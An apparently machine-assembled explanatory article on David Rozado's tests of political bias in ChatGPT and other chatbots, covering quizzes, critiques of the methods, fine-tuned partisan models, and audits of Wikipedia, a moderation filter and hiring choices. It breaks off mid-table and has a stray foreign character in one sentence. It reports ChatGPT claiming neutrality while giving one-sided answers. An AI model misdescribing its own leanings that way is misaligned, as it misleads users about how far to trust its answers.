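# David Rozado's audits of political bias in ChatGPT and other language models

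## Who David Rozado is and what his first ChatGPT tests found

David Rozado is a computer scientist in New Zealand who tests AI chatbots for political and demographic bias. He began in December 2022, within a week of the release of OpenAI's ChatGPT. He gave it four online quizzes that tell people whether they are liberal or conservative, and its answers came out left of center on all four. He later gave such quizzes to 24 models (Rozado, 2024), and in other experiments he retrained a model to lean right and had models choose between job candidates.

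Rozado works at Otago Polytechnic. His first journal article on ChatGPT lists his affiliation as Te Pūkenga, the New Zealand Institute of Skills and Technology, a national body that had absorbed Otago and the country's other polytechnics. A March 2023 Manhattan Institute press release, *New Report Finds Bias in ChatGPT*, gives his rank as associate professor.

Rozado studied bias in language software before he studied chatbots. In 2020 he published a study of word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words. A program computes them from the contexts in which each word appears in a large body of text, so words with similar uses get similar numbers. If the text is prejudiced against a group, the numbers for the group's name can be close to those for unpleasant words. Rozado screened embedding models for bias using large lists of positive and negative words. He argued that researchers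 had concentrated on gender and ethnic bias and had studied other kinds, including political bias, much less.

He has also studied the language of the news media. Campus Reform, a conservative site about US universities, describes him in *Research inconclusive on whether new chatbot is biased against conservatives* as a researcher of left-leaning bias in "establishment sources" such as the press and higher education. He posts results in a Substack newsletter, Rozado's Visual Analytics. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, published two longer reports of his, *Danger in the Machine* (2023) and *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025).

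### How a chatbot is made, and where a political lean could enter

Behind every chatbot is a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. Developers build one in stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to continue raw text, mostly from the internet. The result is a base model, which can carry on a document in a plausible way but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. (Given a question, it may produce five more questions, because web pages often list them.)

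The next step is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of chosen examples. Contractors write good responses to instructions, and the model learns to imitate them. Often, people also rank the model's outputs by quality, and training shifts the model toward the outputs that ranked higher. The result is a conversational model such as ChatGPT. Rozado (2025) makes the same distinction between base and conversational models in the newsletter post that introduced his second Manhattan Institute report.

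A political lean could enter at any of these stages. In an article for the libertarian magazine Reason, *Where Does ChatGPT Fall on the Political Compass?* (2022), Rozado called the pretraining text the most likely source. He reasoned that newspapers, universities and social media platforms probably dominate that text, and that most professionals at those institutions lean left. He linked to surveys of journalists and professors and to reports on Twitter employees' political donations. This evidence is about the people who work at these places. Rozado inferred from it what billions of web pages contain, and he presented this as an inference.

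Rozado took a second possible explanation from the AI researcher Álvaro Barbero Jiménez, who had pointed to the people who rated ChatGPT's outputs. If the raters were unrepresentative of wider society, their preferences could have shaped the model's answers. By the time of the journal article, Rozado had added OpenAI's instructions to the raters and its decisions about design and filters as possible causes, and he no longer ranked the explanations. Testing the finished chatbot cannot distinguish between these explanations. That requires comparing base models with the conversational models built from them, which he did later.

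### How a quiz turns answers into a position

A political orientation test is a multiple-choice questionnaire that places the person taking it on one or more political scales. The Political Compass, the one researchers use most on chatbots, consists of propositions such as "The freer the market, the freer the people". National Review lists the possible answers as "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" and "strongly agree". Agreeing with that proposition counts toward the economic right, and disagreeing counts toward the economic left. Other propositions, such as those on crime or sexual morality, count toward a second scale from authoritarian to libertarian. The two totals place the test-taker at a point on a square with four quadrants.

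The test has no "no opinion" option, so both a program and a person who has never thought about free markets still get a position on the square.

The Pew Research Center's Political Typology Quiz instead matches the test-taker to one of nine groups. Pew's *Where do you fit in the political typology?* compares the result with a nationally representative survey of more than 10,000 US adults, so the quiz's labels are tied to Americans' actual views. On a test without such a survey, the designers decide where the center is. Rozado acknowledged in his 2025 report that these tests "inevitably exhibit their own calibration biases".

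### The first posts, December 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Rozado ran his first tests on December 5 and 6, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT has left-wing bias*, and posted the first results on Substack on December 5. Two days later UnHerd (2022), a British opinion site, reported on the post and retested the proposition about free markets. ChatGPT had answered Rozado with only "Disagree", but it answered UnHerd's writer, Rob Lownie, with "Strongly disagree" and a justification. Both answers fall on the same side but would score differently, which is an early sign that a single run of a quiz is somewhat noisy.

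The Reason article of December 13 covered four tests: the Political Compass, the Pew quiz, the World's Smallest Political Quiz and the Political Spectrum Quiz. All four results were left-leaning. The answers Rozado listed included opposition to the death penalty and support for abortion, a minimum wage, more immigration and higher taxes on the rich. ChatGPT also answered that people who refuse to work should still be entitled to benefits, that abstract art is valuable, and that morality does not need religion. Rozado put the full dialogues online, so readers can check each answer.

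The economics blog Marginal Revolution passed on Rozado's summary in *What are the politics of ChatGPT?* (2022), but stressed two other traits that a left-right scale would not pick up. It said ChatGPT was "pro-Western" and, partly for commercial reasons, "controversy minimizing".

### Movement between releases

Rozado tested ChatGPT again after OpenAI released a new version on December 15. In a follow-up analysis, which he later dated to December 24, he wrote that the answers had "gravitated towards the center in three out of the four tests", as The Decoder quotes him. In his journal article, he gave the number as two of four. The shift was partial by either count. Campus Reform noted that the results still skewed left, and both the first release and the December 15 version were classified as "establishment liberal" on the Pew quiz. Rozado suspected that OpenAI was steering ChatGPT toward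 the center and welcomed it, but his only evidence was the answers.

After the January 9, 2023 release of ChatGPT, Rozado expanded his set of tests from four to fifteen, and nearly all the results were left-leaning. The Decoder treated this as a reversal of the December finding. That reads a lot into the results, because the overall tallies from the two sets are not comparable and Rozado described both December analyses as preliminary and based on limited data. In the journal article he called the December changes "mild oscillations", which seems about right given how few times he had run each test.

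### Fifteen tests of one release

Rozado reported the January results in *The Political Biases of ChatGPT*, which the journal Social Sciences published on March 2, 2023. He used 15 tests, 14 in English and one in Spanish. He pasted each question into the chat window by hand, often adding "please choose one of the following" and the list of permitted answers. He then entered ChatGPT's replies into the online version of the test, which computed the result. The January 9 release refused to answer some of the Pew questions, so for that quiz only he reused answers from the December 15 release.

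Fourteen of the fifteen results were left of center. The exception was the Nolan Test, which rated the answers moderate. Rozado gave the individual results in *Danger in the Machine*:

| Test | Result for ChatGPT's answers |
|---|---|
| Political Compass; Political Spectrum Quiz | Left-libertarian quadrant |
| IDRlabs Political Coordinates, in English and in Spanish | Left-liberal quadrant |
| Eysenck Political Test | Left-liberal |
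| World's Smallest Political Quiz | Progressive |
| Pew Political Typology Quiz (December 15 release) | Establishment liberal |
| IDRlabs Ideologies Test | Closest to progressivism and left-liberalism |
| ISideWith 2023 | Closest to several parties, including the Democrats and the Greens |
| 2006 Political Ideology Selector | Very liberal; Socialist Party |
| Political Ideology Test | Liberal party |
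| Political Bias Test | Left bias on economics and on science |
| 8 Values | Social, peaceful, liberal and progressive on its four axes |
| Survey of Dictionary-Based Isms | Closest to communal rationalism and egalitarianism |
| Nolan Test | Moderate |

Fourteen of the fifteen tests placed ChatGPT on the left, but the tests are not fully independent. Six come from one website, IDRlabs, and the Spanish test is a counterpart of an English one. A label like "communal rationalism" also needs some interpretation to count as left-wing. Still, the tests have different designers and ask about different things, and none placed ChatGPT on the right, so a quirk in a single questionnaire would not explain the results.

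When Rozado asked ChatGPT directly about its politics, it usually replied that it had none and aimed only to give neutral, factual information. It occasionally acknowledged that its training data might contain biases. ChatGPT told UnHerd that language models have no personal beliefs, "so it is not accurate to say that they can be biased", but also said that AI systems can reflect the prejudices in their data.

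This mismatch bothered Rozado at least as much as the scores did. He thinks AI systems should mostly stay neutral on questions of value, and he objected in particular to a product that claims to be neutral while favoring one side. The denials are weak evidence about the model either way, because a chatbot's training shapes what it says about itself just as it shapes its other answers, and ChatGPT had no means of inspecting its own leanings before it answered. But users who believed the denials would have less reason to discount the answers that followed.

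The 15 tests are good evidence that the ChatGPT of January 2023 tended to choose left-leaning answers when pressed to pick from a list. Rozado repeated some tests by hand and saw only mild variation. OpenAI's usage limits kept him from doing this at scale, and ChatGPT did not yet have a public API that would have let him automate the work, so *The Political Biases of ChatGPT* has no proper estimate of how much scores vary between runs.

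Rozado added the instruction to choose to push ChatGPT into taking a stance, and many of its replies contained a disclaimer that it could not take one. He later conceded that forcing a model to pick from a fixed list "does not accurately reflect typical users' interactions with AI systems". Someone who asks for help with an essay on rent control doesn't give the model four answers to choose from, and the quiz results don't show whether the same lean would appear in that essay.

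The scores also don't carry over to other releases, and OpenAI has long since replaced the version Rozado tested. The clearest example is the Pew quiz, which ChatGPT answered in full in mid-December but partly refused less than four weeks later. For *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?*, the newsletter AI as Normal Technology later gave GPT-4, a successor model, 62 questions from another team's study, including the free-market proposition, and got refusals. PsyPost reported that Yifei Liu and colleagues gave the Political Compass to different versions of ChatGPT and found a shift to the right over time. Rozado wrote in the 2023 article that the models' biases are not fixed because companies update them.

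Hartmann and colleagues, a German team, measured the political leanings of that version of ChatGPT at about the same time, without relying on Rozado's tests. Their paper, released in early January 2023, used 630 political statements from the Political Compass and two voting advice applications, which are websites that compare a voter's views with political parties' positions. The team registered the plans for its three experiments in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a striking result afterward. They concluded, in a线 quoted by The Decoder, that ChatGPT had a "pro-environmental, left-libertarian ideology". The voting applications are the most important part of this evidence because they compare ChatGPT's answers with the platforms of real parties rather than with a quiz designer's idea of the center. But both Hartmann's team and Rozado gave ChatGPT ready-made statements, so the agreement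 between their results does not establish how it wrote about politics when users asked in their own words.

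## Measuring the political lean of many models

For his next study, Rozado wrote scripts to do the testing he had done by hand in 2023. *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (Rozado, 2024), published in PLOS ONE, reports the results for 24 conversational models. Each model took each of 11 political orientation tests ten times, for 2,640 completed tests.

He ran the tests in December 2023 and January 2024. The models included OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, and Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI. He also tested models that anyone can download, such as Meta's Llama 2 series and Mistral's models. Rozado chose most of the models from a public leaderboard and skipped near-duplicates, so that several versions of one product wouldn't dominate the average.

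### How the 2024 study worked

The 11 tests contain 401 questions. For each question, a script built a prompt from an opening phrase, the question, the list of permitted answers, and a closing phrase that pushed the model to choose, such as "I select the answer:". The script picked the opening and closing phrases at random from sets of 18 and 28 neutral ones, so no single wording could tilt a whole test. It also cleared the chat history each time, which kept earlier answers from influencing later ones.

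Models often replied with a paragraph instead of one of the permitted answers. Rozado therefore used a second model, OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, to classify each reply as one of the permitted answers or none of them, a method called stance detection. To check the classifications, he rated 119 replies himself and agreed with the second model on 93% of them.

If a reply didn't correspond to any permitted answer, the script repeated the question up to ten times. If that failed, it left the question blank. Three of the tests don't accept blanks, so on those it filled in a random answer, which happened only 105 times in 96,240 questions.

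Because of the retries, the scores reflect only the valid answers each model gave. On average, 11% of a model's replies were invalid, but for GPT-4 the figure was 33%, mostly because it said it had no political preferences. Those refusals did not move GPT-4's score toward the center. Someone who asked each question only once would have gotten fewer answers from GPT-4.

### What the 11 tests found

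The Political Compass scores each axis from -10 to +10, with negative numbers meaning economically left or socially libertarian. The 24 models averaged -3.69 on the economic axis and -4.19 on the social axis, roughly 40% of the way from the center to the edge. Rozado gives a confidence interval of -4.39 to -3.00 for the economic average, which is probably too narrow because the calculation treats the models as 24 independent cases. Some came from the same company, and Rozado suggested that developers may have trained their models on text that ChatGPT wrote, though he doubted that this could explain every result.

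Most of the other tests gave similar results. On the US edition of the iSideWith quiz, the models' answers matched the Democratic and Green parties significantly better than the Republican and Libertarian parties. On the UK edition, they matched Labour, the Liberal Democrats and Sinn Féin better than the Conservatives and the Democratic Unionists. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's chatbot Grok leans much further to the left* reported that Grok also scored left of center.

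The Nolan Test, which had rated ChatGPT moderate a year earlier, rated most of the 24 models centrist and showed no significant lean on its economic axis. The models and procedure were the same as for the other ten tests, so the difference must come from the Nolan Test's questions or scoring. One outlier among 11 tests doesn't overturn the general direction of the results, but Rozado called it a substantial outlier and said that the validity of such tests needs more study.

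A score near the center is also ambiguous because, as Rozado pointed out, a model can get one with moderate views on everything or with strong views that cancel out.

### The forced-choice objection

A few weeks after Rozado first posted the study in February 2024, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) published *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, a critique of the whole method. They found 12 earlier papers that used the Political Compass to test language models. Ten of them, including Rozado's 2023 paper, used prompts meant to make the model pick one of the four answers. The team argued that if a model picks a side only under pressure, its choice is poor evidence of its politics.

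They first gave ten models the Compass's 62 propositions and its four answers without instructing them to choose one. Three of the four GPT models never gave a valid answer, and the fourth gave one. Even the most compliant model, from Mistral, failed to pick an answer about a quarter of the time. The team read 100 of the invalid replies and found that 63% gave arguments for both sides, 22% gave arguments for one side, and only 6% were outright refusals.

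Next they tried different kinds of pressure, up to a prompt that said the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die unless the model chose an answer. GPT-4 still hardly ever chose one. Llama 2 models complied with plain instructions but not with prompts that mentioned bad consequences.

Small changes of wording also moved the scores. GPT-3.5 scored -1.5 on the economic axis and -1.9 on the social axis when the team asked how it "perceives" each proposition, and -3.2 and -4.4 when they asked it to "state" its opinion. That gap is larger than the one between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the Compass's chart for 2020. Across ten wordings, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 propositions, but its scores always stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant, as did those of the Mistral model tested the same way.

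In the last experiment, the two models wrote free-form responses, such as a blog post about the proposition, though the prompt still asked for a clear stance. On about a third of the propositions, each model mostly agreed in the multiple-choice version and mostly disagreed in the written one. Of the changes that affected the economic axis, about two thirds went from a left-leaning answer to a right-leaning one. No proposition flipped from disagreement to agreement, so part of the effect may be that models are more likely to agree with a statement when "agree" is a listed option.

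Rozado replied in the final version of his paper that his results, unlike a spinning arrow, pointed in a similar direction across runs, models and tests. He mainly cited the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of a model's scores over its ten runs as a percentage of their average. The median was 8.03% across all the models he tested and 6.7% for the conversational ones. For a model with an economic score of -3.69, a standard deviation of 6.7% is about a quarter of a point. He accepted the other half of the objection, about forced choice, as "more valid" and recommended that future work look at long, open-ended answers.

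The low variation between Rozado's runs is weaker evidence than it looks that wording has little effect. His script drew a new wording for every question, so each run mixed dozens of wordings, and their effects would mostly cancel out in the total. Röttger and colleagues kept one wording for an entire test, which let its effect build up. Both results can be right, since wording can matter a lot without moving Rozado's averages much.

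Similar scores across ten runs don't rule out bias from the test itself. If a list of answers pushes a model to one side, it will do so in every run. Rozado got better evidence by rerunning the test without the closing phrase that told models to choose. Invalid replies rose from 11% to 20%, but the conversational models' scores hardly changed, so that instruction was not producing the lean. The models were still choosing from a list, however, which could have affected their scores.

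The stable scores show that the results are not random, and some researchers have accepted them on that limited basis. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the Political Compass partly because Rozado's results agreed across tests, and describes its own findings as positions on that test, not as "unconstrained political reasoning".

### Four methods in one ranking

Rozado's 2025 report for the Manhattan Institute was an attempt to meet the objection. He kept three of the quizzes and added three measurements of text that models wrote without a list of answers. The study covered 20 conversational models. (He also included some base models and two that he had deliberately trained to be partisan.)

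The first new method compares a model's vocabulary with that of US politicians. Rozado counted every two-word phrase in remarks from the Congressional Record for 2010 to 2022. For each phrase he computed a chi-squared statistic, which is large when one party uses the phrase much more than the other. He dropped phrases that were rare in the *New York Times*, since those might be congressional jargon, and kept the 1,000 most partisan phrases for each party. The Democratic list includes "gun violence" and "minimum wage", and the Republican list includes "southern border" and "balanced budget".

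Each model then wrote 30 policy recommendations on each of 27 topics and 15 short texts about each of 290 public figures. Rozado measured how far the model's use of the phrases was from each party's with the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), which is zero when two sets of frequencies are identical and grows as they differ. The score is a subtraction:

score = JSD(model, Democrats) − JSD(model, Republicans)

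A negative score means that the model's language is closer to the Democrats'. All 20 conversational models had negative scores.

To check the method, Rozado applied it to a million articles from 48 news outlets and compared the results with media bias ratings from the company AllSides. The correlation was a strong 0.80, which shows that the phrases put the outlets in roughly the right order from left to right. But a correlation stays the same if every score shifts by the same amount, so it can't establish that a score of zero is neutral. Rozado himself noted that Democratic phrases such as "health insurance" may simply be more common in everyday English than Republican ones such as "marine corps", which would make ordinary prose look slightly Democratic.

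For the second method, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini labeled each policy recommendation as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning. For the third, it labeled the texts about public figures as negative, neutral or positive. The recommendations leaned left for every conversational model, and the models generally wrote more positively about left-of-center figures. Some of the difference in tone could come from the figures themselves, since an accurate account of a politician's criminal conviction will read as negative whatever the writer's politics.

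The four methods use different units, so Rozado converted each result to a z-score before averaging them. A z-score is the distance of one result from the group's average, measured in standard deviations:

z = (x − μ) / σ

Here x is the model's result, μ is the average over the models and σ is the standard deviation. As an invented example, suppose recommendations score -1 if they lean left and +1 if they lean right, the models average -0.50, and the standard deviation is 0.10. A model at -0.40 gets a z-score of (-0.40 + 0.50) / 0.10 = +1. If its z-scores on the other three methods are +0.4, -0.2 and +0.8, its combined score is their average, +0.5.

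If every developer retrained its model and all the recommendation scores rose by 0.50, the average would be 0 and our model would be at +0.10, slightly right of center. Its z-score would still be +1, because converting the scores removes their original zero point. Rozado's combined ranking therefore orders the models relative to one another, but doesn't measure how far any of them is from neutral. The evidence that the models lean left at all comes from the four separate results before he combined them.

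Google's small Gemma 1.1 2b ranked as the least biased model, followed by Grok Beta. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 6th, GPT-4o was 17th, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro was 19th, and its Gemini 1.5 Flash was last. Four of the top five are small models. Rozado suggested that base models may appear only mildly biased because their incoherent text blurs the measurements. Something similar could be happening with small conversational models, although a slightly larger Gemma came 16th. He also wrote that a different mix of methods might change the ranking.

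Two of the four methods depend on gpt-4o-mini, which may have a political lean of its own. Rozado ranks the larger GPT-4o among the more biased models. A left-leaning annotator might rate left-leaning recommendations as centrist, making the models look more neutral than they are, or it might err in some less predictable way. The 93% agreement in the 2024 study does little to rule this out, because deciding whether a reply means "agree" is much easier than deciding whether a housing policy is centrist. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* gives an example of results changing with the grader. When the company replaced its usual grader with GPT-5, the even-handedness results changed most for Meta's Llama 4, partly because GPT-5 sometimes gave credit to neutral replies that hadn't done what the user asked.

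### Newer models and human raters

Rozado continued with shorter tests in his newsletter. In January 2025 he compared OpenAI's o1 models, which reason at length before answering, with GPT-4o and GPT-3.5. That month he also reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek had political preferences similar to those of American models.

In April 2025 Rozado gave four political tests to Grok 3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V3, GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick. He found that the models still leaned left overall, with Grok 3 closest to the center on average. According to the Bangkok Post, Grok 3 was closest on three of the four tests. In August 2025 the front page of Rozado's newsletter showed no newer political tests, and he had moved on to hiring decisions and AI flattery.

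People who read Grok's answers, by contrast, saw them as left-leaning. The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had 24 models answer questions on 30 political topics and asked Americans to compare the answers in pairs. The study collected 180,126 judgments from 10,007 people, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). Both Democrats and Republicans saw nearly all the models as slanted toward Democratic views. Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that OpenAI's models seemed the most left-leaning, followed by xAI's, while Google's and DeepSeek's were statistically indistinguishable from neutral. In a later round, which covered models available by late summer 2025, Grok seemed the most left-leaning, and only Gemini did not receive a noticeably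 left-leaning score, as Hall describes in *AI's Political Architecture*.

This method has a clear advantage over an AI annotator because the raters are the kind of people who use chatbots, and Hall says AI graders' ratings often differ from theirs. But the method measures perception, and Hall concedes that a factually correct answer may not seem neutral to everyone.

Some of the disagreement about Grok probably comes from the task, since a model can pick moderate answers from a list and still write a paragraph that favors one side. The tests also used different versions of Grok. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) summarizes a *New York Times* test, which found that by July 2025 xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions, especially on government and the economy, and to the left on about a third,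 mostly on social issues. Rozado's April score for Grok 3 is therefore a poor guide to the answers raters were reading by late summer.

In June 2026, the *Washington Post* tested newer models with the questions from the Westwood study (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). It limited each answer to 30 words and recorded by hand whether the answer contained a left-leaning argument, a right-leaning one or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* lists the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments. The table shows those figures alongside those from the two earlier studies.

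| Company | Rozado's ranking, January 2025 (1 = least biased of 20) | Human raters, May 2025 | *Washington Post*, June 2026: left-only answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 17th | Most left-leaning | GPT-5.5: 80% |
| xAI | Grok Beta: 2nd | Second most left-leaning | Grok 4.3: 40% |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash: 19th and 20th | Near neutral | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 7% |
| DeepSeek | Not in the ranking | Near neutral | V4 Pro: 70% |

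OpenAI's models do poorly in all three columns. Google's go from last place to the most balanced, and it's hard to say why, because both the models and the methods changed. Google may have made Gemini more even-handed. It's also possible that Gemini 1.5 would have done well on the *Post*'s test, which gives credit for mentioning both sides and doesn't measure how warmly a model writes about politicians.

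The *Post* asked each question five times and found the results fairly stable, but OpenAI said it couldn't replicate them. Anthropic objected that people don't normally use Claude this way. The objection is fair with regard to the format, since 30 words barely leave room for one argument. One critic who reran the test on GPT-5.5 got a similar result with the *Post*'s instructions, but the share of left-only answers fell to 62% without the word limit and 34% without any of the instructions.

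The critic also objected to some of the questions. One was whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources. The *Post* counted "no" as the left-leaning answer, although most Republicans would probably say no too. With such questions removed as well, 16% of GPT-5.5's answers and none of Claude Opus 4.8's were left-only. The instructions also told models not to give "the essay" a title, which may have encouraged them to argue a case. Westwood's team used the same instructions with a higher word limit, so the answers their raters read could have some of the same problem.

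An answer can mention both sides and still favor one. The critic had two newer AI models check the answers to the remaining questions for any overall preference, and they found at least a slight leftward preference in 73% of GPT-5.5's answers and 30% of Claude's. The *Post* found that Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93% of its answers, but that figure doesn't show which side Gemini made sound better.

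## Experiments on fine-tuning and on unequal treatment

In February 2023, two months after his first tests of ChatGPT, Rozado trained a model to lean right instead of left. He fine-tuned davinci, an OpenAI GPT-3 model that shared a recent ancestor with ChatGPT, on right-leaning answers and half-jokingly named the result RightWingGPT. In a post quoted at length in Marginal Revolution's *RightWingGPT* (2023), he put the computing cost of trying out, training and testing the model at under $300.

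Rozado wanted a rough mirror image of ChatGPT. The training answers favored traditional family values, low taxes, a strong military and patriotism, and accepted some loss of civil liberties in exchange for protection from crime and terrorism. He pictured folding the square political chart along the diagonal from top left to bottom right, so that the two models would land on roughly the same spot. For example, a model at -4 on the economic axis and -5 on the social axis has its mirror image at +5 and +4.

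The training set began with 354 right-leaning answers to questions from 11 political orientation tests and 489 longer answers to political questions, according to a passage of the post quoted in *The Crazy Years*, a thread on the Scanalyst forum. Rozado's Manhattan Institute brief, published a month after the post, gives the second number as 224. Rozado selected and edited the answers by hand, drawing on common Republican views and on writers such as Thomas Sowell and Milton Friedman. Another OpenAI model then reworded the material, expanding it to 5,282 question-and-answer pairs.

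RightWingGPT scored right of center on political tests, as a model trained on answers to such tests should. Rozado writes that he scored it on different tests from the ones in the training data, so it wasn't just repeating memorized answers. But political tests ask about many of the same issues in much the same format, so a model doesn't have to generalize very far from one to another. Rozado also invited some people to chat with RightWingGPT in a private demo, and all of them agreed that it leaned right. This is some evidence that it leaned right in longer answers too, though invited testers are not a very demanding check.

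### Left, right and moderate versions of one model

For the 2024 study, Rozado repeated the exercise with gpt-3.5-turbo and much more text. He made three models, running each through its training text twice. The lengths below are in tokens (words or parts of words).

| Model | Main sources | Text snippets | Total length |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeftWingGPT | *The Atlantic*, *The New Yorker*; books by writers such as Bill McKibben and Joseph Stiglitz | 34,434 | 7.6 million tokens |
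| RightWingGPT | *National Review*, *The American Conservative*; books by writers such as Roger Scruton and Thomas Sowell | 31,848 | 6.8 million tokens |
| DepolarizingGPT | The Institute for Cultural Evolution, a think tank; Steve McIntosh's book *Developmental Politics* | 14,293 | 17.1 million tokens |

He added answers that gpt-3.5-turbo had written with the desired slant, so each model learned partly from text produced by its own starting point.

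On the political tests, LeftWingGPT moved left and RightWingGPT moved right. DepolarizingGPT, which Rozado trained to combine left- and right-leaning perspectives, scored closer to the center on average.

The 2025 study provides better evidence because the models had to write. Rozado found that the policy recommendations of LeftWingGPT and RightWingGPT mostly matched their intended politics, as did their tone toward politicians. LeftWingGPT used many more Democratic phrases than Republican ones, but RightWingGPT favored Republican phrases only slightly. Rozado suggests that LeftWingGPT may be more partisan, or that Republican phrases may be rarer in ordinary English. Another possible reason is that gpt-3.5-turbo already leaned left, so fine-tuning had to shift it further to produce RightWingGPT.

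Other researchers have also fine-tuned existing language models toward specific ideologies. *PoliTune*, a paper on political and economic bias, describes a method for doing this without the expense of pretraining new models.

### Pretraining or fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning can give a model a political lean, but this doesn't establish that it gave ChatGPT and its competitors theirs. Summaries of Rozado's work often conflate the two claims. Mind Matters' *Are Chatbots Biased?* (2024) introduces his results by saying that a chatbot will "believe" whatever its trainer intended. That is a loose but fair description of RightWingGPT, but it doesn't explain how the commercial models came to lean left. Rozado caused some of the confusion by writing in his newsletter that the experiment suggested "the critical role" of fine-tuning, though he said in the same post that his analysis could not determine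 where the lean came from.

To look for the source of the political lean, Rozado gave his 11 tests to five base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families, and they scored close to the center. The Decoder reported the contrast with the fine-tuned models, which leaned left. Fine-tuning appears to be responsible.

The base models scored near the political center, but so did a hypothetical model that Rozado scored as if it picked its answers at random, so noise would produce such a score whatever a model learned in pretraining. On average, 42% of the base models' replies matched none of the permitted answers, often because they were nonsense, compared with 11% for the conversational models. Even the replies that counted as valid are doubtful. When Rozado classified 110 base-model replies by hand, he agreed with the automated stance detection on only 56% of them.

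A base model might therefore have absorbed a left lean that becomes visible only once the model can answer questions coherently. In that case, even politically neutral fine-tuning would reveal the lean. Rozado raises this possibility and writes that his evidence "can neither conclusively support nor reject it".

His 2025 results make pretraining a slightly more likely source of the left lean. This time Rozado tested six base models and began each test prompt with a few neutral questions and answers to show the model how to respond. The political tests still put the base models near the center, but the other three methods found a mild left lean, weaker than the one in conversational models. Rozado considers whether later training amplified the lean or the base models' incoherent writing hid part of it, but he doesn't choose between these explanations.

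He has also become more cautious about his original theory that newspapers and universities are the source of the models' political lean. Companies rarely disclose their training data, but based on models whose data is public, he now thinks news articles, academic papers and Wikipedia make up only a minor part of it. He doesn't accuse developers of adding the lean on purpose. The people who write and rate training examples might pass on cultural norms without noticing, or give the answers they think their employer wants.

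One could fine-tune a base model only on nonpolitical examples, such as cooking and coding, and then test it for political bias. A lean would suggest that the bias came from pretraining. But fine-tuning could still be the source if, as Rozado suspects, models may extend norms from nonpolitical examples to political topics.

### Wikipedia as a possible source

In *Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?* (2024), Rozado measured how favorably English Wikipedia articles, which are part of the text used to train language models, mention people and organizations on the left and right. He collected 1,628 political terms, mostly names, and took nearly all of them from existing lists so that he couldn't pick examples to suit a conclusion. He then used gpt-3.5-turbo to label each mention in sampled paragraphs from a 2022 copy of Wikipedia as negative (-1), neutral (0) or positive (+1). He aimed for 200 paragraphs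 per term and obtained about 175,000 labels.

Right-leaning names tended to appear with more negative sentiment than left-leaning ones. Rozado calls the difference "mild to moderate". He found it for US presidents, members of Congress, governors, Supreme Court justices, journalists and news outlets, and for Western prime ministers. He found no such pattern for British members of Parliament or American think tanks.

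Bayer (2024) reviewed the report in *Is Wikipedia Politically Biased? Perhaps*, written for the Signpost, a newspaper about Wikipedia. Bayer credits Rozado for publishing his data and using outside lists, but notes that he seems to have skipped the usual step of checking the labels against human raters. (Rozado did confirm that "prosperity" scored as positive and "Joseph Goebbels" as negative, but those are easy cases.) Bayer reproduces the labels for the last term in the dataset, the Yankee Institute, a free-market think tank in Connecticut. The only negative label is for a sentence saying that a union had clashed with the institute. One of the positive labels is for a paragraph that lists a politician's new board seats and mentions the institute in passing. In these cases the label seems to reflect the events described around the name more than any judgment of the institute.

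Rozado treats equal average sentiment as the unbiased baseline. Bayer points out that, under Wikipedia's policy, articles should instead represent the views in reliable sources fairly and in proportion. If those sources are harsher about one party's politicians, an article can follow the policy and still fail Rozado's test. Conservatives can reply that Wikipedia's choice of reliable sources is biased, and sentiment scores can't show whether it is. Most of the groups in the study are also American, while Wikipedia's editors and readers are international.

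To look for a link to AI, Rozado compared word embeddings computed from Wikipedia with OpenAI's. He measured how closely each set associated the political terms with positive and negative words, and found a mild-to-moderate correlation between the two. He thinks Wikipedia probably influenced the models, but concedes that a third factor could have influenced both. News coverage is an obvious candidate, since Wikipedia's editors cite it and AI companies train models on it.

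### The moderation audit

In his other experiments, Rozado kept the model the same and changed only who the text was about. He began with OpenAI's moderation system, a separate model that scored text for hate and other violations so that developers could block it. In January 2023 he combined 356 negative adjectives with 19 sentence templates to make 6,764 hostile sentences, then ran the full set for each group, changing only the group's name.

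Rozado reported that the system was much more likely to flag a remark about women than the identical remark about men. It also gave higher hate scores to remarks about liberals and Democrats than to the same remarks about conservatives and Republicans. Disabled, Black and gay people were near the top of the ranking, and wealthy people and Republicans were at the bottom. Rozado wrote that the system usually protected groups the left sees as disadvantaged, but noted that it gave little protection to old people, poor people or people with little education.

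The target's gender accounted for about 8% of the variation in scores across sentences about women and men. Party accounted for about 2% across sentences about Democrats and Republicans. So the filter was mostly responding to other things, presumably the adjective and the phrasing, but the group did affect the score when everything else was the same.

The audit doesn't explain why the filter treated groups differently. A classifier trained on real abuse might learn to react more strongly to groups that are often targets, without anyone intending it. The results concern a filter that OpenAI was using in January 2023, and they don't show how ChatGPT itself wrote about these groups.

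### Choosing between two job candidates

In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) had 22 models choose between pairs of candidates for jobs in 70 professions. AI models wrote the CVs and job descriptions, with instructions to leave out names and any sign of gender. Rozado then put a man's name on one CV and a woman's on the other. He gave each model every pair twice, with the names swapped the second time.

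Take an invented pair of CVs for a nursing job:

| | Listed first: CV 1 | Listed second: CV 2 |
|---|---|---|
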